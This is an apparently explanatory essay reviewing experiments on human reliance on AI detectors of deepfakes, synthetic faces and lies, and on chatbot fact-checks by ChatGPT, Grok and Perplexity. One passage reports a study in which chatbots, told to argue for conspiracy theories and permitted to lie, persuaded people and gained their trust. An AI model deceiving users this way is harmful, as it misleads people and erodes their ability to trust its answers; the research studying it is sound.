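In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions with 133 students and added advice from eleven linguists. The students gave the linguists' estimates a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and those of earlier students 0.322. But the linguists' estimates were the least accurate, with a score of 69.2, perhaps because Fu and Hanaki had not paid them for accuracy. The students didn't know these scores, so they had to rely on reputation. That may also be why the faces experiment showed no difference between AI and human guidance, since unspecified humans have no reputation.

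Students gave ChatGPT less weight in 2025 than in the earlier sessions. Fu and Hanaki think this is because beliefs about AI detection had changed, but the 2025 students were also different people and answered the survey before the task instead of after it.

GPT-4 did badly at this task by today's standards. The prompt may have lowered its performance, because it asked how real the news was rather than how much of it a person had written. Someone who moved her own guess only halfway toward the verdict of one of the best current text detectors would lose much of the detector's benefit.

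### The older finding that people ignore good detectors

The best-known evidence of underreliance comes from experiments on deepfake videos. For *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies with 15,016 people in total, using the detector that won the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest. In one study, participants used a slider to show how sure they were that a video was genuine or a deepfake. They then saw the model's estimated probability that it was a deepfake and could move the slider. According to Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), participants updated their answers 24% of the time and changed their minds 12% of the time. In the other half of those updates, they presumably became more or less confident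 without crossing the middle of the slider.

The 12% figure understates how often people switched when the model disagreed with them, because it includes videos where the model agreed and they had no reason to change their minds. People judging alone were right 66% of the time, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022). *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed part of the data and put the model's accuracy at 78% on the 54 videos involved. If people and the model made mistakes independently, they would have disagreed on about 41% of the videos (0.66 × 0.22 + 0.34 × 0.78). People would then have switched in about 29% of disagreements (12 ÷ 41).

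Groh and colleagues found that inaccurate predictions often made people less accurate. Overall, though, people's accuracy rose from 66% to 73% when they saw the model's predictions, and Groh and colleagues reported that this was better than either people or the model did alone. *Diverse Misinformation* gives the model's accuracy as only 65%. This figure and the 78% also given for the model probably refer to different sets of videos. If 78% is the right comparison, people would have done better still by accepting every prediction.

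The gap was much larger in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022). Each participant judged 18 faces without help and then 18 new ones with AI support. In each set, six faces were real and twelve came from image generators of the time. Without help, people correctly identified 65.7% of the real faces and 51.9% of the synthetic ones, about 56.5% overall.

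Boyd and colleagues then made up sets of verdicts with chosen accuracy rates and gave each set to about 50 new participants. When the verdicts were right 90% of the time, participants were right only 63.2% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by always answering "synthetic". When the verdicts were right 10% of the time, participants scored 56.6%, so the bad advice did almost no harm.

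Accuracy rose to 65.2% when Boyd and colleagues told people, correctly, that the good detector was right 90% of the time. It was 62.4% among those told, falsely, that the detector was right only 60% of the time. The differences are in the expected direction, but individual scores varied so much that differences of two or three points between groups of 50 could easily be chance. At best, stating the detector's accuracy honestly closed a small part of the gap.

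### Why the studies disagree

These results are easier to compare as estimates of how often people who would have disagreed with a verdict followed it instead. In Pearson's experiment, half of the predictions were wrong, so people who ignored them would have agreed with 50% of them, however skilled they were. Participants agreed with 59.5%. They therefore followed the prediction in 9.5 of every 50 cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed, or 19%. The table applies the same reasoning to the other studies, and assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the detector's.

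| Experiment | Verdicts that were right | How often people gave way (estimate) | Accuracy without verdicts | Accuracy with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues, faces | 50% | 19% | 67% | 66% |
| Zhou and colleagues, faces | 50% | 26% to 35% | not reported | not reported |
| Boyd and colleagues, bad detector | 10% | 5% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Boyd and colleagues, good detector | 90% | 17% | 56.5% | 63.2% |
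| Groh and colleagues, videos | 78% | about 29% | 66% | 73% |

Pearson's participants had guidance no better than chance and Boyd's had excellent guidance, yet both groups gave way to it about equally often. This looks like overreliance in Pearson's study, where any reliance was too much, and underreliance in Boyd's, where the detector was far better than the participants. If Pearson's guidance had been right 90% of the time, and people had still accepted 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the incorrect ones, they would have scored about 74%, which is seven points better than they did alone and 16 points worse than the guidance.

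Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, covering skin cancer, hotel reviews, deepfakes and other subjects. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they accepted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they were reluctant to take any. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted them correctly about 21 times and incorrectly about 13 times. By switching only some of the time, they gained about seven correct answers and lost two or three. Switching every time would have gained 21 and lost 13, a larger net gain. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the same shortfall in lie detection, where people reached an AUC of 0.76 with help from a model that scored 0.90 alone.

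People followed wrong verdicts more often in some studies than in others where the verdicts were equally accurate, so the error rate can't be the only factor. Four other explanations are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Whether people can see the errors.** Without feedback, people can check a detector only against their own judgement, so a weak judge will think a good detector is bad. Someone who classifies 56.5% of faces correctly will disagree with Boyd's 90% detector on about 8 of 18 faces and with the 10% detector on about 10, a difference that is hard to notice. The participants still deferred less often to the bad detector, perhaps because some of its errors were easy to see. They identified 94% of the faces from ProGAN, an early generator, as fake, so calling one of those authentic would have looked obviously wrong. But they identified only about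 a quarter of the faces from StyleGAN2, a later generator, so a correct verdict on those usually looked wrong.

This may also be why automation bias was much stronger in the mammogram experiment, where the first ten suggestions were all correct. None of the face and video experiments here began with a similar run of correct suggestions. Someone who has used a chatbot successfully for a year may be more like the radiologists than Pearson's participants.

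**Confidence in one's own judgment.** Josephs and colleagues showed 298 people videos and then told them, in text or through a visual effect, whether each one was fake. The verdicts were always right. People who were more confident in their first answers revised them less often (a partial correlation of −0.39, controlling for accuracy), but their accuracy had no such relationship with revising. This fits the finding that people overrate their skill at spotting deepfakes. However, the analysis was exploratory, and initial confidence and initial accuracy overlapped so heavily that their effects are hard to separate.

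Task difficulty doesn't explain the differences between these studies, although people often rely more on advice when a task is hard. Boyd's participants found the faces harder to judge than Pearson's did, but deferred to the AI about as often. In the hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people correctly judged whether reviews were genuine only 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, yet people followed the AI too little. Fu and Hanaki expected their students to rely more on advice for articles that mixed human and AI writing, but they didn't. This is a weak test of difficulty, because the mixed articles turned out not to be harder.

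**Attitudes to AI.** Pearson's participants with less negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when the guidance supposedly came from AI. Trust in other people had no similar effect among those with human guidance. Pearson measured attitudes after the task, so the experience could have shaped the answers. Fu and Hanaki's students gave more weight to whichever source they believed was better at the task, but those who used ChatGPT more often did not give it more weight. In Zhou's experiment, average trust in the detectors was below the scale's midpoint, and trust scores didn't predict whether people followed a verdict.

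Attitudes probably help explain why individuals differ, but a favourable attitude is harmful only when the AI is bad. Pearson and colleagues mention a face-matching study in which people with favourable beliefs about an automated system gained the most from it. In an experiment where the AI's advice is worthless, people with such beliefs can only be harmed by them.

### What a half-wrong detector cannot show

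Researchers have good reasons to make the AI wrong half the time. A detector that was right 95% of the time would be wrong on only four of Pearson's 80 faces, too few to say much about any one person. A 50% error rate also gives a clear baseline, because a person who ignores the verdicts will agree with half of them on average. But a verdict that is right half the time on a two-way question carries no information, so the best policy is to ignore it. An experiment of this kind therefore can't show people benefiting from a verdict, or measure how much benefit they miss by rejecting one.

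Studies in which half the verdicts are wrong also can't show how people treat a detector that deserves some trust. The 74% estimate for Pearson's participants assumes that people would defer to good guidance as often as to bad, but Boyd's participants deferred to the bad detector 5% of the time and to the good one 17% of the time. People might also accept a good detector's rare mistakes more readily than those of a detector that is constantly wrong. These studies could therefore understate how often people accept a reliable detector's mistakes, which is the main danger with a tool like Pangram.

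In Zhou's experiment, the high error rate also contradicted the instructions. Each detector wrongly flagged 8 of the 16 real faces, whereas a 3% false positive rate would produce about 0.5 false flags on average and a 30% rate about 5. Participants who were good at recognising real faces had reason to doubt the stated rates, which may partly explain why those rates had so little effect.

Finally, Pearson and colleagues distributed the errors so that each face had a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others, which left no pattern for people to learn. Real detectors fail more often on short texts, videos shared on social media and material from unfamiliar generators, and a user who knows this can be more suspicious in those cases. An experiment designed this way can't measure that skill. A better test would use a real detector's verdicts, include extra examples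 of its typical mistakes, and report separately how often people followed correct and incorrect verdicts. Readers could then work out the result for the detector's accuracy in practice, as long as the number of mistakes people saw didn't change their behaviour too much.

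## What happens when the AI judges whether a person is lying?

Accepting that a speaker is lying means treating that person as a liar, while accepting that a picture is fake usually doesn't involve accusing anyone in particular. Researchers expected this to make people reluctant to follow AI verdicts about honesty, and in some ways it does. But the largest difference in their experiments is between people who asked for the verdict and people who received it unasked.

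### Why people rarely call anyone a liar

The usual starting point is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed. It holds that people believe what others tell them, without even considering that it might be a lie, unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a contradiction. For example, psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant in a study, and the real participants almost never suspect it (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). Levine considers the default sensible, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

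Asking people to judge someone's honesty can itself make them suspicious, but they still lean towards belief, though less strongly. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people without special training correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall. Making people more suspicious helps them judge lies more accurately but truths less accurately, and Levine reports that these effects roughly cancel out.

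*Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) describes a rival explanation for the lean towards belief, in which people who lack good cues make an "educated guess", knowing that most communication is honest. If this fully explained the lean, it should disappear when people learn that half of the statements they are judging are lies.

Von Schenk and her co-authors add a social reason why people hold back from accusing others of lying. A false accusation harms the accused, and the accuser may have to answer for it. Since people are bad at spotting lies, it is safer to say nothing. An algorithm could make people more willing to accuse by being right more often and by giving them something to blame. People may not show the same restraint with anonymous content. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis, with over 190,000 participants,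 in which people rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information.

### An experiment with accusations that cost money

For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues first asked 986 people to describe something they planned to do the next weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement about another participant's plan, and earned £2 if a later reader believed it. After quality checks, 1,536 statements remained, half of them lies. The researchers used these to train and test BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, always testing it on statements it hadn't been trained on. It classified 67% correctly, including 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

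In May 2023, 2,040 Americans each judged whether one statement was a lie, knowing that half of the statements were. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgement. Calling a statement a lie cost its author part of their pay, even if the accusation was false.

The researchers divided these judges into four groups of 510. The Baseline group judged alone and didn't know about the algorithm. The Forced group automatically saw its prediction, either "true statement" or "false statement". The Choice group could buy the prediction for £0.05. The Blocked group had the same offer, but anyone who accepted it got a refund and a message that the prediction was unavailable. This group shows whether people who want the prediction are more inclined to accuse others of lying even without seeing it. Judges in all groups except Baseline read that the algorithm did better than people on average, but not by how much.

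The numbers of right and wrong accusations in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Group | Judges who accused | Right accusations | False accusations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Blocked | 23% | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Forced | 30% | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Choice | 32% | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 64% | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Only 19% of the Baseline judges accused anyone, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. They cannot have held back because they assumed lying was rare, but they might have done so because of what an accusation would cost the statement's author.

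Showing everyone the prediction raised the accusation rate to 30%, and nearly all of the additional accusations were correct. Some of this was probably luck, because the Baseline judges' accusations were right only 41% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. If they had been right half the time, the Forced group would have made about 45 more correct accusations than they did and 12 more false ones. The Choice group accused about as often as the Forced group, but made 18 more false accusations and was no more accurate than chance.

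About 31% of the Choice group bought the prediction. When the prediction was "false statement", 85% of these buyers accused the author, compared with 40% of the Forced group. The buyers probably weren't much more inclined to accuse people to begin with. In the Blocked group, 28% of those who asked for the prediction and didn't get it accused the author, compared with 21% of those who didn't ask. That difference could be due to chance.

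Von Schenk and colleagues also report that the Forced group accepted 87% of "true" predictions and only 40% of "false" ones, and conclude that people comply more readily when they don't have to accuse anyone. But 81% of the Baseline judges believed the author without help, so it is fairer to count how many judgments the predictions changed. "False" predictions raised accusations from 19% to 40%, changing the judgment of about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have believed the author. "True" predictions cut accusations from 19% to 13%, changing the judgment of about a third of those who would otherwise have accused. Both figures are close to the rates at which people abandoned their own judgment for verdicts about faces and videos. People's reluctance to accuse therefore shows mostly in the judgments they make without the AI, and much less in how they respond to its verdict.

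The same calculation for the buyers, with the disappointed buyers in the Blocked group as the starting point, gives about 80% in both directions.

Some judges who resisted the AI's accusations may have done so out of kindness. When the AI predicted that a statement was false, its author was lying 63% of the time. Accusing the author would have raised a judge's chance of the £0.50 bonus from 37% to 63%, a gain worth about 13p on average, but it would certainly have taken money from a stranger.

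### Confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* appears to show people rejecting AI accusations. Its 373 participants each judged ten statements about surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines, some of which contained lies. Beside each statement was a verdict from a fictitious AI model on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), where a score further from zero meant greater confidence. The researchers made the verdicts right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, told each group its figure, and randomly assigned each verdict one of five confidence levels.

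Loconte and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's rating and the AI's. After a "lie" verdict from the 89% model, the average gap grew from 8 points at the AI's lowest confidence level to 26 at its highest. With the 54% model, it grew from 6 to 40. They concluded that people reject accusations more as the AI becomes more confident.

The measure makes this result hard to avoid. Someone who ignored the AI and always chose +10 would be about 15 points away from a hesitant accusation and 55 points away from a very confident one. But the participants' own ratings show that they believed confident accusations more than hesitant ones. With the 89% model, they averaged roughly +3 after the most hesitant accusations and −19 after the most confident ones, a drop only about half as large as the drop in the AI's own ratings. With the 54% model, the average fell only from about +1 to −6,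 which is sensible because that model was barely better than a coin toss.

People still leaned towards belief. After the 89% model's most confident "truthful" verdicts, their ratings averaged about +30, much further from zero than −19. Fear of harming someone is a weak explanation, because participants earned nothing for being right and had no reason to think that the people they were judging would suffer. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, also notes that the task was hypothetical. Overconfidence may have contributed, as people who thought they were better than the AI strayed further from its verdicts (correlation of 0.34).

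### Overruling the machine

In an earlier experiment, people relied on the AI even less. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) trained a program on word counts from 1,640 true and false descriptions of people's plans for the coming week. It classified 69% of new descriptions correctly. They then asked 586 people to rate descriptions on a slider from truthful to deceptive, with a small bonus for each correct answer. One group started from the neutral midpoint. Another started from the program's estimate and could move the slider anywhere. A third started from the estimate but could move the slider by at most 10 points out of 100.

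| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People who could overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

Kleinberg and Verschuere conclude that people made the results less accurate by overruling the program. But the second and third rows are so similar that people may have ignored it instead. Their final answers agreed with the program's 47% of the time, the same rate as for people who never saw its estimates. One reason may be that the estimates were often inconclusive. The program rated 180 of the 325 descriptions as between 40% and 60% likely to be deceptive, and the participants didn't know how accurate it was.

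Organisations often send those uncertain cases to human reviewers. The program was right on 62% of them, and the people who could overrule it were right on 55%.

### Two kinds of people, or two situations

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest. People who received a verdict unasked ignored it when they knew nothing about its accuracy, gave way to it about a quarter to a third of the time when they knew it beat the average person, and moved roughly halfway toward it when they knew it was right 89% of the time. This trend is only suggestive because it comes from different experiments with different displays. But it fits the result within Loconte's study, where people followed the 89%-accurate model more closely than the 54%-accurate one.

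Von Schenk and colleagues argue that the people who paid for a verdict are a distinct group. If about 30% of the Forced group would have paid for one, and those people accused as often as the buyers did, then the other 70% must have accused about 20% of the time. That is the Baseline rate, so they must have disregarded the prediction.

A stricter test also supports the argument. If 31% of the Forced judges had behaved like the buyers and the rest like the people who declined to buy, 40% would have accused the person of lying after a "false" prediction and 15% after a "true" one. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

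But the same figures could arise if everyone in the Forced group had about a three in ten chance of following the prediction. Each judge saw only one statement, and nobody asked the Forced group whether they would have wanted the prediction. Being asked may also change how people behave. Someone who has just paid for an answer may feel committed to using it, and von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free prediction might attract more users who comply less. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask everyone whether they want the verdict, then show it to a random half, whatever they answered.

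In the experiment, people were more likely to request the prediction if they thought the algorithm outperformed the average human or themselves, and less likely if they expected many false accusations. How guilty they would feel about a wrong accusation made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that people requested the prediction because they wanted to judge correctly, although those who bought it may still have found it easier to accuse someone when they could blame the algorithm.

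### "A human makes the final decision"

Organisations often promise that a person will review an algorithm's recommendations. These experiments suggest that such review offers little protection when the reviewer chose to consult the algorithm. Buyers followed its predictions 88% of the time, so they were unlikely to overrule it when it wrongly flagged an author.

Reviewers who receive the verdict unasked do protect some honest people from false accusations, but not by telling them apart from liars. Kleinberg and Verschuere's program wrongly flagged 40% of the truthful descriptions, and people who could overrule it reduced that to 24%. However, they flagged liars at almost the same rate (25%), so their accusations were practically useless for identifying who was lying. Setting a stricter threshold for the program would also have spared honest people, and would have caught more liars than the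 reviewers did.

Whether the reluctance to accuse counts as an error depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed lie. In von Schenk's experiment, a "false statement" prediction was right 63% of the time, so accusing someone on that basis makes sense only if a false accusation is less than 1.7 times as bad as a missed lie. Most people would probably consider it much worse than that when someone's job or liberty is at stake. A reviewer who believed most of the people the algorithm flagged would then be acting reasonably, although the experimenters would record a loss of accuracy.

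The reluctance may also depend on the reviewer's role. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that experts were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions when they thought the source was an AI rather than a human. This may be partly because marking an essay down doesn't require calling its writer a liar. A teacher who runs a student's essay through an AI detector, however, has asked for the verdict and taken on the job of accusing.

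### From weekend plans to border checks

Interviews differ from these experiments in ways that affect both the machine and the person using it. In the experiments, people lied because a researcher told them to, in a few written sentences about plans that no reader could check. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory catch lies mainly by weighing motives, checking facts, using what they already know and encouraging honesty, and they do much better this way than experiments suggest. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who says he will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which it doesn't serve. An interviewer who notices this has a good reason to overrule a "truthful" verdict. Readers of weekend plans seldom have such a reason, so their failure to improve on the machine doesn't show that interviewers would fail too.

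It is also hard to predict an AI's accuracy in one setting from its accuracy in another. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to judge people's honesty in 12 studies. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one study Gemini correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Because it called about 81% of honest people liars, its accusations were almost no evidence of lying. When people talked about friends, it instead tended to judge them honest.

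Newer models can do far better on at least some material. In *Lie detection and language models*, Philosophy bear (2026) tested them on 319 statements in which people truthfully or falsely claimed to like or dislike someone they knew. With enough information, the models reached up to 94% accuracy. None of these people feared prison or deportation, and lies may be easier or harder to detect in interviewees who do.

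Even 94% accuracy would be too low for screening large numbers of people, because few of them are lying about anything that matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying. Von Schenk's algorithm would flag 81 of the liars and about 4,660 honest travellers, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be lying. A model that was right 94% of the time about both liars and honest people would flag 94 liars and 594 honest travellers, so about 14% of the people it flagged would be lying. In this example, the ordinary habit of believing people would be more accurate than either model.

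Border officers may be less reluctant to accuse people of lying, because suspicion is part of their job. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that people may also tolerate suspicion of outsiders more than suspicion of their own group. They mention that Frontex, the European border agency, has pilot-tested lie-detection algorithms on asylum seekers. Officers there would face few of the social consequences that may have held back the judges in the experiment, so compliance at a border could be far higher than the experiment's 40%.

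Governments have also adopted lie-detection methods before anyone had shown that they worked. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that the United States spent $900 million between 2007 and 2013 on training airport staff to spot suspicious behaviour, including fleeting facial expressions, without first validating the method. The Pentagon now seems more cautious. Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that it had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After Sternstein asked about criticism of these plans, the agency that vets security clearances said that its work to modernise the polygraph did not include large language models or the analysis of voices and facial expressions. The agency did not address other models in its slides that scan speech and writing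 for signs of deception, much as the algorithms in these experiments did.

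## Do chatbot fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate?

A claim in the news is usually easier to check than a stranger's honesty, because other people have often reported on the same events. A chatbot can search those reports in seconds and confirm or reject the claim. Chatbot fact-checks did not improve readers' judgement in the first large experiment to test them. Newer chatbots seem to make people's beliefs more accurate on average, although they still make serious mistakes about pictures and breaking news.

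### A good record on false headlines, and no benefit

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it on social media. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, some could click a button to read ChatGPT's answer, and the rest saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers first posted the study in 2023 and used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old.

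ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It was far worse at recognising true headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false. It was unsure about the other 13, often replying that the event was possible but that it had no information about it.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none. That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 10-point loss to a 0.9-point gain. Discernment hardly changed when the fact-checks were optional. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

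Because everyone saw the same headlines, it is possible to work out how much each kind of answer contributed to the result:

change in discernment = average change in belief in true headlines − average change in belief in false headlines

| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 of 20 | not detectable | not detectable |
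| True | Unsure | 13 of 20 | not detectable | not detectable |
| True | False | 4 of 20 | −12.75 points | −2.6 points |
| False | False | 18 of 20 | not detectable | not detectable |
| False | Unsure | 2 of 20 | +9.1 points | −0.9 points |

Six headlines therefore account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost. ChatGPT's 18 correct rejections did almost nothing to offset them.

An accurate answer helps a reader only if it changes a belief that would otherwise have been wrong. In this experiment, fact-checks seem to have had little room to help with the false headlines, because even the human ones barely changed how many people believed them. Human fact-checks added 18 points to discernment, and 15.6 of those came from people believing more of the true headlines. ChatGPT was accurate on the false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, where a fact-check could have helped. Its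 average accuracy was a poor guide to its benefit because the average gave every verdict equal weight.

ChatGPT's unsure answers were also informative, because 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about (87%) were true. Someone who knew this and read "unsure" as "probably true" would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly. The participants didn't know this, and their belief in the 13 true headlines didn't detectably change. They did believe the two false ones more often, but two headlines are too few to show that unsure answers generally make people believe false claims.

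Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the other half opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check believed the headline 29 points more often than people who didn't. The fact-check probably didn't cause this, because the same answers had no such effect on people who had to see them. It is more likely that people clicked on headlines they already found believable, or that people who open every fact-check are more trusting in general. By contrast, people who paid for a lie-detection verdict followed it 88% of the time. Clicking on a free answer apparently involves less commitment to using it than paying for one does.

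### What newer chatbots do to beliefs

A more recent experiment had a better result. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The participants' beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks.

The difference is probably mainly because newer chatbots can look things up. A model that relies on what it learned in training cannot confirm last week's news, and ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines. DeVerna later worked on a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models did poorly, even with web search or extra reasoning. When the researchers gave them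 the most relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best setup's macro F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Macro F1 measures how well a model assigns every type of rating, and a score of 1 is perfect. The summaries came close to giving the models the answers, so the 0.90 is weak evidence of how well a chatbot can check a new claim, but it does show that the models could use a good fact-check when they had one.

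Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and true arguments had no consistent advantage. People who talked to the misleading chatbot rated it as more informative and collaborative than the others rated theirs, and came away trusting AI more. A user's good opinion of an answer is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

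These were long conversations with a chatbot told to persuade, unlike a one-line reply on X, and fact-checking chatbots are not normally told to lie. Costello and colleagues found that telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced how much they misled people. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Later corrections also reversed the damage.

A fact-check can also fail because the reader doesn't trust its source. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. This is probably because Grok belongs to a company run by Elon Musk, who has worked for Donald Trump's administration, while few people associate Perplexity with a party. Yet Grok's ratings don't seem to favor Musk's political side. On X, both chatbots were more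 likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, as are professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters.

A chatbot may even have an advantage with people who distrust human fact-checkers. An experiment with 1,450 Republicans, described on the London School of Economics' USAPP blog (2025), compared ways to stop them from engaging with misinformation posted by other Republicans. The researchers concluded that AI fact-checks might work best. However, the experiment measured engagement with posts, and people can stop sharing a claim and still believe it.

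### Who asks, and how often the answers agree

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X built it into the platform in March 2025. Perplexity runs a similar account. Renault and colleagues collected the English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the two bots between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of their paper counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives the figure from a more recent version, 1,555,275.

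People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. The partisan split in the survey experiment matters less in practice than it might, because many of Grok's users belong to the party expected to trust it. But a Democrat who sees Grok's answer under someone else's post may not believe it.

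When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. The remaining third or so were milder disagreements, such as when only one bot gave a mixed verdict. At least one bot was wrong in each true-false contradiction, so at least 6.8% of their combined verdicts on these posts were outright errors. The true rate could be much higher, because the bots may also have given the same wrong verdict on some posts.

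Comparisons with human fact-checkers are harder to interpret because the paper's two versions report different results. In the newer version, which used 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The earlier version used only 100 posts and put Grok's agreement at 54.5% and the fact-checkers' at 64.0%, a statistically significant gap. Articles that cite the earlier version make Grok look worse than the newer figures do. The researchers may have tested different forms of Grok for the two versions, because the earlier one reported that the model did better when they accessed it directly than through the public bot.

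Professional fact-checkers choose different ratings for two in every five posts, so the right rating for many of these posts must be a matter of degree or depend on which part of the post one checks. Grok is therefore not necessarily wrong 42% of the time. By this measure, it agrees with a fact-checker nearly as often as another fact-checker would. But similar rates of agreement can hide different kinds of mistakes. Two professionals might disagree over whether an exaggerated statistic is false or only misleading, while a chatbot might also call an invented event real.

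### Confirming what is true

People worry mainly that chatbots might endorse falsehoods, but people also need help with true claims that they wrongly doubt. In DeVerna's experiment, nearly all of the benefit of human fact-checks came from confirming true headlines. Wack and Warren's data suggest that confirmation of true claims is also about half of what people on X ask for.

Researchers took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After removing deleted posts and questions about replies, they had 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts. Grok ruled true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of those true. Including mixed verdicts and refusals, the figures were 40.0% true, 37.9% false, 20.0% mixed and 2.1% declined.

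Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted Grok's answers into these categories. Two people checked 100 of them and almost always agreed with Claude on which answers meant "true" or "false", though Claude used the mixed category more often. Some of the questions were jokes or jabs at the poster, and Claude classed nearly a quarter of the questions as rhetorical or not really questions. Excluding that quarter raised the share of true verdicts only slightly, to 53.2%.

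These results all depend on Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the questions to a version of Perplexity that searches the web. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. It also judged most of the claims with mixed verdicts to be accurate. This agreement is weaker evidence if both systems read the same web pages, but it does rule out that Grok was answering at random or agreeing with everyone.

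These rates and DeVerna's results allow a rough estimate of how Grok's verdicts affect belief in true claims. A human fact-check raised belief in a true headline by 15.6 points on average, and a wrong "false" from ChatGPT lowered it by 12.75. If a correct "true" from a chatbot works as well as a human fact-check, its verdicts on true claims raise belief on average when more than about 45% of them are right. ChatGPT 3.5 ruled on seven true headlines and got three right, or 43%. Judged against Perplexity's conclusions, Grok in 2026 got about 82% right, which would raise belief in the true claims it rules on by about ten points. This estimate assumes that Perplexity is correct and that people trust Grok as much as they trusted the human fact-checks. Still, the gap between 43% and 82% is big enough to explain why an experiment with a modern chatbot found a benefit and the 2023 experiment didn't.

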